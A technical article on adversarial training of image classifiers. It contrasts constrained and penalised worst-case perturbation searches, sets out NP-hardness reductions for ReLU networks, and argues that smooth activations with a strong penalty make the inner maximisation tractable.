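# Smooth and ReLU Networks in the Search for Worst-Case Adversarial Perturbations

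## Worst-case perturbations and the two ways of posing the problem

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the output wrong. Most research uses image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a score for each possible label. In a demonstration by Locus Lab (2019), Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, a network correctly labelled 47 of 50 small photographs. A search program then altered each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for a person to see, and the network mislabelled all 50.

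The usual defence is adversarial training. For each training example, a program searches for the small change that raises the network's error the most, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) argued that the difficulty of this search depends on the network's activation function, which each unit applies to its input. They argued that the search is NP-hard for networks that use ReLU, a common activation function with a sharp corner at zero. NP-hard means roughly that no fast method works in every case. They also argued that plain hill-climbing solves the problem if the activation function is smooth and the penalty on large changes is strong enough.

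### Training against the worst case

The input x is a list of numbers, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights, which training adjusts. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the network does on that example. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

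Ordinary training lowers the average loss over n training examples. Adversarial training lowers the average of the *worst* loss near each example. In the form studied by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the objective for a finite training set is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),$$

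where δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations open to the adversary. The maximum over δ, with the weights held fixed, is the inner maximisation. Because it sits inside the minimum, the adversary moves second and can tailor δ to whatever weights the training has produced.

The effect can be large. In *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, Kolter and Mądry (2018) trained a small ReLU network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.1% of the clean test digits, and 71% after an attack that could shift each pixel by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A network of the same design, trained adversarially, misclassified 2.8% under the same attack. MNIST is an easy data set, so these numbers are unlikely to carry over to photographs. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, March 2026)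 still counts adversarial training among the most effective defences.

Training this way requires the gradient of a maximum with respect to the weights. Under Danskin's theorem, one can compute this gradient by finding the maximising δ, then differentiating the ordinary loss at x + δ while holding δ constant. The theorem requires a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximiser. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither, because their networks contain ReLU units and their search is approximate, but the method still steadily lowered their adversarial loss.

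Kolter and Mądry report that the quality of the trained network depends directly on how well the inner search does. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a crude search, a one-step attack with large perturbations, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of examples that the attack produces and had no robustness against a multi-step attack.

### A hard limit, or a price on distance

There are two ways to keep the perturbation small. The constrained problem sets a hard limit:

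$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y).$$

The set S is usually either a ball, which holds every δ of Euclidean length at most ε, or a box, which holds every δ that changes no coordinate by more than ε. The problem is to find the input with the highest loss among all inputs within this distance of x. Perturbations within the limit carry no penalty, and larger ones are forbidden.

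The penalised problem has no limit. It charges for distance instead:

$$\max_{x'}\ \ \ell(\theta;\,x',\,y)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

The goal is to find the input with the highest loss after subtracting a penalty proportional to its squared Euclidean distance from x. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty, and a larger γ means smaller perturbations. In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues subtract γ times the squared distance, without the factor of one half, so their experimental values of γ must be doubled to fit the formula above. For example, their γ = 2 is γ = 4 here.

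To see the difference between the two problems, suppose the loss is linear near x, with gradient g. In the constrained problem with a ball of radius ε, the best perturbation has length exactly ε whether the loss is steep or nearly flat, and it raises the loss by ε‖g‖. In the penalised problem, the best perturbation is g/γ, so its length is proportional to the steepness of the loss.

That unevenness is deliberate, because it lets the adversary make larger changes to the examples where they do more damage. Sinha and colleagues start by limiting how far the whole data distribution may shift, measured by a transport cost called the Wasserstein distance. They then replace that limit with a penalty, which gives the penalised problem for each example. Their training method, WRM, solves this problem approximately for one sampled example at a time and then updates the weights.

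The two problems are close relatives. Suppose someone solves the penalised problem exactly and the solution lies at distance r from x. Then it is also the worst input in the ball of radius r, because any better input in that ball would have had a higher loss and no higher charge. An exact solution also says something about every other radius. If the maximum of the penalised problem is φ, then no perturbation of length at most ε can push the loss above

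$$\varphi+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\varepsilon^2 ,$$

since the charge on such a perturbation is at most γε²/2.

A constrained problem does not always have an equivalent penalised problem. Suppose the input has one coordinate, x = 0, and the loss is kt²/2 with k > 0, so that it is lowest at x. When γ is above k, the best solution to the penalised problem is to leave x unchanged. When γ is below k, the objective grows without bound, and when γ = k, every point gives the same value. The constrained problem with ε = 1 has solutions at 1 and −1, but no value of γ singles them out. Choosing the penalised problem therefore gives up some control over the size of the perturbation, and Sinha and colleagues state that they give up a prescribed amount of robustness.

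### What an attack establishes

The basic tool for either problem is gradient ascent: compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input, take a small step in that direction, repeat. For the constrained problem one must also stay inside the allowed set, and the standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, handles this by moving back to the nearest allowed point after every step. (The name says descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss.) With a box, the step usually follows only the sign of each gradient coordinate:

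$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(\theta;x^{t},y)\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. A single step of this kind, with α equal to ε, is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which solves the box problem exactly if the loss is linear. The attack by Locus Lab on the 50 photographs was PGD with steps of 2/255, plus a second projection that kept the pixel values valid. The average loss went from 0.23 at the start to 11.4 after sixteen steps.

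The loss at any δ an attack returns is at most the true maximum, so an attack gives a *lower bound* on the worst case. An attack that fools the network shows that the network is not robust at that input. If the attack fails, the network may be robust, or the search may have missed a perturbation that fools it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes a search procedure from a proof and warns that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness.

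Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. The network and the allowed set of perturbations were the same each time, and only the search improved. The true worst-case accuracy on those images is therefore at most 45.8%, but these results give no lower bound. A defence can also look robust only because the attack searches poorly. Yu and colleagues recall that many published defences had hidden or distorted the gradients that attacks rely on, and failed against stronger attacks.

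A guarantee needs an *upper bound*, a number that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere in the allowed set. With cross-entropy, for example, an upper bound below ln 2 (about 0.69) proves that the network classifies every input in the set correctly, because the correct label always keeps more than half of the probability. One way to get an upper bound is to find the exact maximum. Exact solvers do this by combinatorial search, but Kolter and Mądry rule them out for training because they would have to solve an integer program for each example on each pass through the data.

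Relaxing the problem takes less computation. It enlarges the set of outputs that the network could produce until the maximum is easy to compute, but this makes the bound looser. Locus Lab tried a relaxation on a toy network with twelve data points in the plane and certified eight of them. For three of the other four, the allowed region crossed the decision boundary. The last point was safe, but the relaxation was too loose to prove it.

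### When hill-climbing reaches the top

Gradient ascent stops at the top of whatever hill it happens to be on. If the objective has many hills, the top it reaches may be far below the highest one. A *concave* function rules this out. Its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points, so any local maximum is the global maximum. A *strongly concave* function curves downwards by at least a fixed amount μ > 0 in every direction:

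$$f(x')\ \le\ f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),\,x'-x\rangle-\frac{\mu}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

Such a function has only one maximum, and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. If the gradient of f changes by at most M per unit of distance, each update with step size 1/M multiplies the squared distance to the maximum by at most 1 − μ/M. When M is ten times μ, less than 1% of the squared distance remains after 44 steps.

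The loss of a neural network, as a function of the input, is generally not concave. What matters for the penalised problem is how sharply it bends upwards. The smoothness constant L is the smallest number for which

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)-\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x',y)\|_2\ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

holds for all pairs of inputs. Where the loss has second derivatives, L bounds every eigenvalue of its Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), positive or negative. The charge for distance lowers each eigenvalue by γ, so a γ above L makes the penalised objective strongly concave, and this is the observation on which Sinha and colleagues build.

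However, L can overstate how large γ must be, because the penalty only has to cancel the upward curvature, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the eigenvalues everywhere lie between −10 and 1, L can be as large as 10, but any γ above 1 is enough.

### Four activation functions

Activations come in because they are where a network's own curvature originates. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output, f(x) = Σ aₖ σ(wₖ·x + bₖ), where σ is the activation. Its Hessian with respect to the input is

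$$\nabla_x^2 f(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\sigma''(w_k\cdot x+b_k)\,w_k w_k^{\top}.$$

Every term has σ″ and the weights as factors, with wₖ appearing twice, so a small σ″ alone does not ensure a small L.

| Activation | Formula | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) | about 0.096 |
| Softplus with sharpness β | (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βt)) | β/4 |
| ELU with scale 1 | t for t > 0, eᵗ − 1 for t ≤ 0 | 1 |
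| ReLU | max(0, t) | unbounded at the kink |

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) work out the sigmoid's second derivative as S(1 − S)(1 − 2S), where S is the sigmoid. The sigmoid figure follows from this formula. They also give the bound of 0.25 for softplus at β = 1, and Yu and colleagues give the general bound β/4, though they write the sharpness as α.

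ReLU's slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where the slope jumps, so a ReLU network generally has no finite L. Softplus is a rounded ReLU, and a larger β makes the rounding tighter. At β = 10, softplus differs from ReLU by at most 0.07 and its largest second derivative is 2.5. At β = 100, those numbers are 0.007 and 25. Smoothness is therefore a matter of degree, and a smooth network can approximate a ReLU network as closely as desired if L is allowed to be large.

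The exponential linear unit (ELU) has slope 1 to the right of zero. Its left branch is a(eᵗ − 1), where a is the scale, so its slope just left of zero is a. Unless a = 1, the derivative jumps at zero, as ReLU's does, and no finite L exists. Even when a = 1, the second derivative jumps from 1 to 0, so Yu and colleagues are slightly imprecise when they list ELU as twice-differentiable. A finite L still exists in that case, because it requires only that the derivative be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate. Sinha and colleagues specify scale 1 for the ELU network in their synthetic experiment.

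### What NP-hardness says, and four views

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

The hardness result for ReLU networks goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which showed how to encode any logic puzzle of a certain type as a question about a ReLU network. The result depends on the network's nonlinearity. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that if every unit merely passes its input along, the question reduces to linear programming, which computers solve fast.

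NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances. It rules out a fast method that works for every network (unless P = NP), but the networks people actually train may be far easier than ones that encode a logic puzzle. The hard cases do not seem to depend on perfectly tuned weights, since *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that random noise on the weights does not remove the difficulty. However, this result concerns noisy versions of networks built from logic puzzles, so it does not show that networks trained on photographs are also hard cases.

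This leaves room for four views. The first is that ReLU makes the worst case intractable, so nobody who trains a ReLU network adversarially can be sure they trained against the right perturbations. The second is that a smooth loss with a strong enough penalty makes the worst case tractable, and gradient ascent provably finds it. The third, more practical view is that gradient attacks on ReLU networks already come close enough to the worst case, whatever the theory shows about the hardest instances. The fourth is that smooth networks are just as hard as ReLU networks once the penalty is weak, so tractability comes much more from keeping the perturbations small than from the choice of activation.

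## The case that ReLU networks make the worst case intractable

The first view rests on a construction that turns a logic puzzle into a ReLU network. Finding the worst-case perturbation for that network also solves the puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to solve such puzzles in general. The construction is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which part of a ReLU network makes the search hard.

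### The puzzle

The puzzle is 3-SAT. Its variables are each true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and a formula joins clauses with "and". Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example, with four variables and three clauses:

$$(A\text{ or }B\text{ or }C)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not }A\text{ or }B\text{ or not }C)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not }B\text{ or }C\text{ or }D).$$

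The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. In this example they can, with the first three variables true and the last one false. Four variables allow only 16 choices, but 100 variables allow about 10³⁰.

Some formulas have no solution. One example consists of the eight clauses that use each of three variables once, with one clause for every pattern of negations. Any assignment of values to the variables makes exactly one of the eight clauses false.

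3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that a computer can quickly translate any other problem in NP into it. Researchers can therefore prove that a new problem is NP-hard by finding a quick translation of 3-SAT into it, called a reduction.

### A formula made of ReLU units

Write true as 1 and false as 0. The proof in *Reluplex* assembles the network from small parts, or gadgets, one for each logical operation:

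$$\begin{aligned}\text{not}(x)&=1-x,\\ \text{or}(x_1,x_2,x_3)&=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3),\\ \text{and}(y_1,\dots,y_m)&=y_1+\dots+y_m.\end{aligned}$$

If all three inputs of the "or" gadget are 0, the ReLU term is 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU term is 0 and the gadget outputs 1, however many of the inputs are 1. A plain sum would give 2 or 3 for a clause with several true literals, and the surplus could offset a false clause in the total. The "and" gadget adds the m clause outputs, so the total is m only if every clause is true.

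Two of the gadgets contain no ReLU, but the whole network can still be built from ReLU units. Sälzer and Lange point out that a pair of units can pass any value t along unchanged, since t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

For the example formula, the network gives these results:

| Input (A, B, C, D) | Sum of literals in each clause | Clause outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
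| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 1½, 1½, 1½ | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The first input fails the second clause, and the second input solves the puzzle. The third input is a problem because it sets every variable to ½. Every literal is then ½ too, negated or not, so each clause sums to 1½ and outputs 1. This happens for every formula with three literals per clause, including the one with eight clauses and no solution. On that formula, the total is 7 at each of the eight true-or-false inputs and 8 at the midpoint. Any other input with all its coordinates between ⅓ and ⅔ also makes every clause output 1.

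The total computed by the network built so far is a concave function of the input, because each clause contributes a constant minus a ReLU of a linear expression. Every local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and its value is always m, so the network does not yet encode a hard problem.

### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

The reduction must rule out inputs that lie between true and false. Linear constraints on the input cannot do this, because they always define a convex region, and any convex region that contains all the true-or-false points also contains their midpoint. The network itself therefore has to detect the in-between inputs.

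The *Reluplex* proof limits each input to the range from 0 to 1 and attaches one more gadget to it, with ε a very small number:

$$\text{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x)+\text{ReLU}(x-1+\varepsilon).$$

The proof then requires this gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues claimed that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange found that the claim is false. With ε = 0.01, both terms are zero at x = 0.02 and at x = 0.5, so the output is 0, which the requirement allows. For any ε up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0 and ε, so the requirement excludes nothing. The midpoint therefore meets all the conditions for every formula, and under the construction as first published, every formula would appear to have a solution.

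Their repair is a gadget with its kink at ½:

$$b(x)=\text{ReLU}\left(\tfrac12-x\right)+\text{ReLU}\left(x-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12=\left|x-\tfrac12\right|-\tfrac12.$$

The output must now be exactly 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. It is −0.02 at x = 0.02, −½ at x = ½, and positive outside the range from 0 to 1. With one such gadget on every input and the condition that the total equals m, the reduction is correct, so the theorem holds despite the error in its first proof. Katz and colleagues had also published their own repair in a longer version of the paper in 2021.

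The 0-or-1 gadget is the source of all the difficulty, as a variant in the same paper shows. Sälzer and Lange replace each "or" gadget with an ordinary sum of literals and require each sum to be at least 1. The only remaining ReLU units are the pairs inside the 0-or-1 gadgets, each of which takes a single input, and the problem is still NP-hard. The V shape of |x − ½| makes it hard. At the bottom of the V, the slope jumps from −1 to 1, which is upward curvature concentrated at one point.

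### One hidden layer and one output

Conditions on many outputs at once look unlike the inner maximisation, which has one loss to raise. Sälzer and Lange close most of that distance by merging the gadgets into a network with a single hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the output is

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x_i-\tfrac12\right|-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{ReLU}\left(1-\ell_{j1}-\ell_{j2}-\ell_{j3}\right),$$

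where each ℓ is a literal of clause j, either x or 1 − x. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so the network has 2n + m of them. The example formula needs 11.

If every input is between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only at the corners of the box, where all inputs are 0 or 1. The second sum cannot raise the output, and at a corner it subtracts 1 for each false clause. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

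This is the familiar constrained problem of finding the highest output when each coordinate can change by up to ½ from the midpoint. In the example, s is 0 at the midpoint, 1 at (1, 0, 1, 0) and 2 at the solution (1, 1, 1, 0).

The V shape can keep hill-climbing from getting from the first of those corners to the second. As B rises from 0 towards 1, starting at (1, 0, 1, 0), the gain from the false clause at first exactly cancels the loss from the V, so s stays at 1. Only after B passes ½ does s start to climb, and it reaches 2 at the far corner. No small step from the first corner raises the output, so gradient ascent that arrives there stops.

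One could hope that the maximum is at least easy to estimate. It is not, as a short calculation with this network shows. Suppose that the formula has no solution, and that each clause uses three different variables. Take any x in the box, round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let uᵢ be the distance that coordinate i moves. Some clause is false at the rounded point. Its three literals are 0 there, so at x itself they equal the distances u of its three variables, say a, b and c. Hence

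$$s(x)\ \le\ \frac n2-\sum_i u_i-\left(1-u_a-u_b-u_c\right)\ \le\ \frac n2-1.$$

The maximum is therefore n/2 if the formula has a solution and at most n/2 − 1 if it has none. Any method that computes the maximum with an error below ½ decides 3-SAT.

The problem also doesn't need finely tuned weights or large perturbations to be hard. Sälzer and Lange prove that it remains NP-hard when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive fraction or a fixed negative fraction, whatever those two fractions are, though the networks in this proof are deeper, with eight layers. Shrinking the box from ½ to 8/255 leaves the problem just as hard if the first-layer weights grow about sixteenfold and the biases shift to match. A small perturbation limit therefore helps only if the weights are also limited.

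### When there are few ReLU units

Each ReLU unit is either on and passes its input along, or off and outputs 0. Fixing the state of every unit reduces the network to one linear formula and turns the states into linear inequalities on the input. For the first V in s, for example, the states show whether x₁ is above or below ½. Finding the highest output under those inequalities is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time.

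A network with k units has at most 2ᵏ combinations of states, so one can solve a linear program for each and keep the best answer. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed bound, however many inputs there are. The example has 11 units and so needs at most 2,048 linear programs. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, which have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, although solvers can skip most of them in practice.

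With a small adjustment, the method also covers cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With two labels, cross-entropy rises with the wrong label's lead over the right one, so maximising the lead also maximises the loss. With ten labels, nine linear programs per combination, one for each wrong label, are enough to find out whether any wrong label can outscore the right one.

The list of states also fills a second gap in the *Reluplex* proof. Katz and colleagues claimed that their problem is NP-complete, which requires it to be in NP, so every "yes" must have a proof that can be checked quickly. They offered the input itself as that proof, but the input consists of real numbers, and they gave no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of states, with one bit for each unit, and check it by solving the linear program. A solvable linear program with fractions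 as coefficients has a solution of moderate length, so a short input exists.

This second gap does not weaken the claim of intractability, which depends only on the problem being at least as hard as 3-SAT. Membership in NP shows that the problem is no harder than 3-SAT.

### From a yes-or-no question to the highest loss

Sinha and colleagues carry the result over to the loss in Lemma 2 of their appendix. The lemma considers feedforward ReLU networks and a box of perturbations

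$$\mathcal U=\{u:\ v\le u\le w\},\qquad v<w,$$

around an example z. It assumes that the problem

$$\max_{u\in\mathcal U}\ \ell(\theta;\,z+u)$$

is an NP-optimisation problem. This means that the size of a solution grows at most polynomially with the number of input coordinates, and that a computer can check in polynomial time whether u lies in the box and what the loss is. The conclusion is that *there exists* θ such that the maximisation is NP-hard.

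The proof replaces the maximisation with a yes-or-no question: is there a perturbation in the box that brings the loss to at least b? Sinha and colleagues credit *Reluplex* with the reduction from 3-SAT to this question, after "appropriate scaling" of the weights and the box. Anyone who can compute the highest loss can answer the question by comparing that loss with b. The maximisation is therefore at least as hard as the question, and a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

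The reduction they cite is the one with the faulty gadget, but the network with one hidden layer can replace it. In a classifier with two labels, let s be the wrong label's score and fix the right label's score at 0. The cross-entropy loss is then ln(1 + eˢ). For a formula with four variables, the highest loss is ln(1 + e²), about 2.13, if the formula has a solution, and at most ln(1 + e), about 1.31, if it has none. Setting b = 1.7 separates the two cases.

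The phrase "there exists θ" has to be read as referring to an infinite family of networks, with each network's weights encoding a different formula, because NP-hardness only makes sense for such a family. A single fixed network has a fixed number of ReLU units, so it falls under the polynomial case above. Read this way, the lemma is sound, and it implies that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time inner search in adversarial training can be guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for every ReLU network. The lemma covers only perturbations constrained to a box, so the penalised problem needs a separate argument.

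### Networks only four units wide

The network with one hidden layer is wide, since it gives every variable its own input and its own pair of units. Narrow networks can also be hard to analyze. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input brings a network's output to a target value, even when the network reads a single number between 0 and 1 and has at most four units in each hidden layer.

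One number now has to hold the whole assignment. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, the first true and the second false, the input is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The network reads the first digit, checks it against a clause, moves it to the end of the number and goes on to the next digit. After going through every digit, it starts on the next clause, so the depth grows in proportion to the number of variables times the number of clauses, while the width stays the same.

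The digits 0 and 2 are left out to keep a gap between numbers that begin with 1, which lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that begin with 3, which lie between ¾ and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it needs this gap to change from one reading to the other.

Almost every number between 0 and 1 contains a forbidden digit somewhere, which is the old difficulty of the in-between inputs in a new form. The counterpart of the 0-or-1 gadget is a function that the network applies once per variable:

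$$F(x)=\begin{cases}4x-1 & \text{if } \tfrac14\le x<\tfrac12,\\ 4x-3 & \text{if } \tfrac34\le x\le 1,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the first digit is 1 or 3, F removes it and shifts the remaining digits one place left. Otherwise F gives 1, and F(1) = 1. The valid code 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0. The input ½ goes to 1 and stays there. After n steps, exactly the 2ⁿ valid codes have reached 0.

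F has jumps, so a ReLU network can only approximate it, using steep ramps in place of the jumps. The ramps create some false zeros. Much of the proof shows that these zeros lie close enough to properly formed numbers for a later part of the network to correct them.

The problem is easy at width 1, because the network's function only rises or only falls and has few pieces. Widths 2 and 3 remain open for arbitrary inputs, though width 3 is hard if inputs must be valid codes. Together with the result for one hidden layer, this means that neither limiting depth nor limiting width is enough to make the problem tractable. A fixed limit on the total number of ReLU units is enough, but it rules out networks of useful size.

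### Approximate answers

A nearly worst-case perturbation could be enough for adversarial training. Whether a fast method can guarantee finding even that depends on how we measure closeness to the worst case.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, study the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, where size is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates this minimum size within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

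The reduction starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a list that together contain every element. The network has one input for each set and one "or" gadget for each element, which outputs 1 if any set containing that element has input 1. The final output turns positive when every element is covered. Starting from an input of all zeros, choosing a set adds one unit of distance, so the smallest successful perturbation is exactly as large as the smallest cover. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate within a logarithmic factor.

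That description fits inputs restricted to 0 and 1. For real inputs, Weng and colleagues add the gadget

$$-\text{ReLU}(\delta-u)+\text{ReLU}(u-1+\delta),$$

where δ is 1 divided by the number of sets. This is the faulty *Reluplex* gadget with one sign reversed, and the reversal makes it work: the output is positive only when u exceeds 1 − δ, so a half-chosen set counts for nothing. The constant in the theorem is a little generous, however. In the proof n counts the elements, and the network for real inputs has more units than elements. The logarithmic growth survives this correction.

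A result about the smallest successful perturbation does not bound the error in the highest loss. The calculation with one hidden layer gave a gap of 1 in the loss, but the output can be as large as n/2. With 1,000 variables, an error of ½ would be 0.1% of the maximum, which would rarely matter.

Bournez and colleagues obtain a gap that grows with the number of clauses, m. They extend their narrow network to output the number of false clauses, then use a theorem by Johan Håstad. He proved that it is NP-hard to tell formulas with a solution from formulas in which no assignment satisfies much more than ⅞ of the clauses, the fraction that random guessing satisfies on average. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate the network's lowest output to within (1/16 − η)m for any constant η > 0. For 1,600 clauses, that is an error of nearly 100 clauses.

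In a companion paper, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, consider a network four units wide whose outputs all lie between 0 and 1. They apply the same network to its own output again and again, up to a given number of steps, which amounts to running one very deep network. Estimating the worst-case output to within any fixed error below ¼ is then NP-hard. For comparison, someone who always answers ½ without looking at the network is never wrong by more than ½. A guaranteed fast method could therefore improve on blind guessing by a factor of two at most. (The same paper extends hardness to smooth activations, which bears on the fourth view.)

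The approximation results considerably strengthen the case for intractability because they show that even approximating the worst case can be hard. However, they concern networks designed to be difficult.

### Attacking a network and training a robust one

Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that an attacker faces an NP-complete problem in deciding whether a ReLU classifier gives a different label to any input within a given radius of the original. The problem remains NP-complete when all inputs have a fixed number of digits, as the pixel values of a digital image do, and when the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

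Proving that no such input exists is coNP-complete. Running the network on an adversarial input confirms that the attack works, but robustness has no short proof in general unless NP equals coNP.

Training a robust network is harder still, because it requires weights for which every input within the radius keeps its label, whereas an attack needs only one input that changes it. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such weights is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, even when the network must be robust at only one input. This class contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question instantly. Most complexity theorists expect it to be strictly larger than NP. If they are right, even solving the inner maximisation exactly and instantly would not make robust training easy in the worst case.

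The theorem depends on limiting which weights the trainer may choose. Without a limit, the trainer could set every weight to zero, and the network would assign every input the same label, which no perturbation could change. Marro and Lombardi therefore include a very general rule for which weights are valid. An actual trainer wants accuracy on ordinary data, which is a more specific requirement and could be easier or harder to meet.

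They suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why new attacks have broken so many published defences. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only the worst case, but point out that logic problems with the same two-layer structure are much harder than 3-SAT in practice too. The suggestion is plausible, but the broken defences are weak evidence for it, because many of them had only hidden or distorted their gradients.

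## The case for a smooth loss and a strong penalty

In the hardness constructions, the output bends upwards so sharply that two distant perturbations can each be the best in their own neighbourhood. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by requiring the loss to bend only gradually, then subtracting a penalty that bends upwards more sharply than the loss can. The penalised loss has one peak, and gradient ascent reaches it at a predictable speed.

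### Why there is only one peak

With the weights and the label fixed, write ℓ(x′) for the loss and h for the penalised objective:

$$h(x')=\ell(x')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

Take any two inputs u and v. On the way from u to v, the gradient of ℓ drifts from its value at u by at most L times the distance travelled. Adding up that drift along the way gives

$$\ell(v)\ \le\ \ell(u)+\langle\nabla\ell(u),\,v-u\rangle+\frac{L}{2}\|v-u\|_2^2 .$$

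The penalty is quadratic, so its expansion around u is exact:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|v-x\|_2^2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\|u-x\|_2^2+\gamma\langle u-x,\,v-u\rangle+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|v-u\|_2^2 .$$

Subtracting the penalty from the loss leaves

$$h(v)\ \le\ h(u)+\langle\nabla h(u),\,v-u\rangle-\frac{\gamma-L}{2}\|v-u\|_2^2 .$$

When γ is greater than L, this is the definition of strong concavity with μ = γ − L. L is the only property of the network that the argument uses, so depth and width matter only through their effect on L. Sinha and colleagues state the result for any cost function that curves upwards at least as fast as half the squared distance.

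The gradient of h is zero at the peak x\*, which means that

$$x^*=x+\frac{1}{\gamma}\nabla\ell(x^*).$$

For a linear loss, this is the perturbation g/γ. For a curved loss, the gradient on the right is evaluated at the peak, so finding the peak takes several steps.

### How fast gradient ascent gets there

Sinha and colleagues say only that the ascent converges linearly, which is the optimisation term for a geometric rate. The rate itself takes a few lines to derive. One step of size η moves u to u + η∇h(u). If the same step is applied to u and v, the difference between the two new points is

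$$(1-\eta\gamma)(u-v)+\eta\big(\nabla\ell(u)-\nabla\ell(v)\big),$$

and its length is at most (|1 − ηγ| + ηL) times the length of u − v. Now let v be the peak, which the step leaves where it is. With η = 1/(γ + L), both terms in the factor equal L/(γ + L), so each step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most

$$\frac{2L}{\gamma+L},$$

which is below 1 exactly when γ is above L.

A step size of 1/γ makes the term 1 − ηγ vanish and reduces the factor to L/γ. With γ = 2L, fifteen such steps shrink the distance by a factor of about 33,000. With γ = 1.1L, they shrink it by a factor of only about 4, so when the penalty is barely above L, convergence is guaranteed but takes many steps.

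Strong concavity also tells us how much an unfinished ascent has missed. Maximising the right-hand side of the concavity inequality over v shows that the highest value of h, written φ as before, satisfies

$$\varphi\ \le\ h(u)+\frac{\|\nabla h(u)\|_2^2}{2(\gamma-L)}$$

for every input u. An ordinary attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Here the same run gives an upper bound as well, computed from the gradient at the point where it stopped. However, the bound is a proof only if L is a proven bound for the network in question.

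### Only upward curvature has to go

The penalty only has to cancel upward curvature, so optimisation theorists replace L with a one-sided condition. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls a function ρ-weakly convex if adding (ρ/2) times the squared norm makes it convex, and notes that a ρ-Lipschitz gradient is sufficient. A function is ρ-weakly concave if subtracting that term makes it concave.

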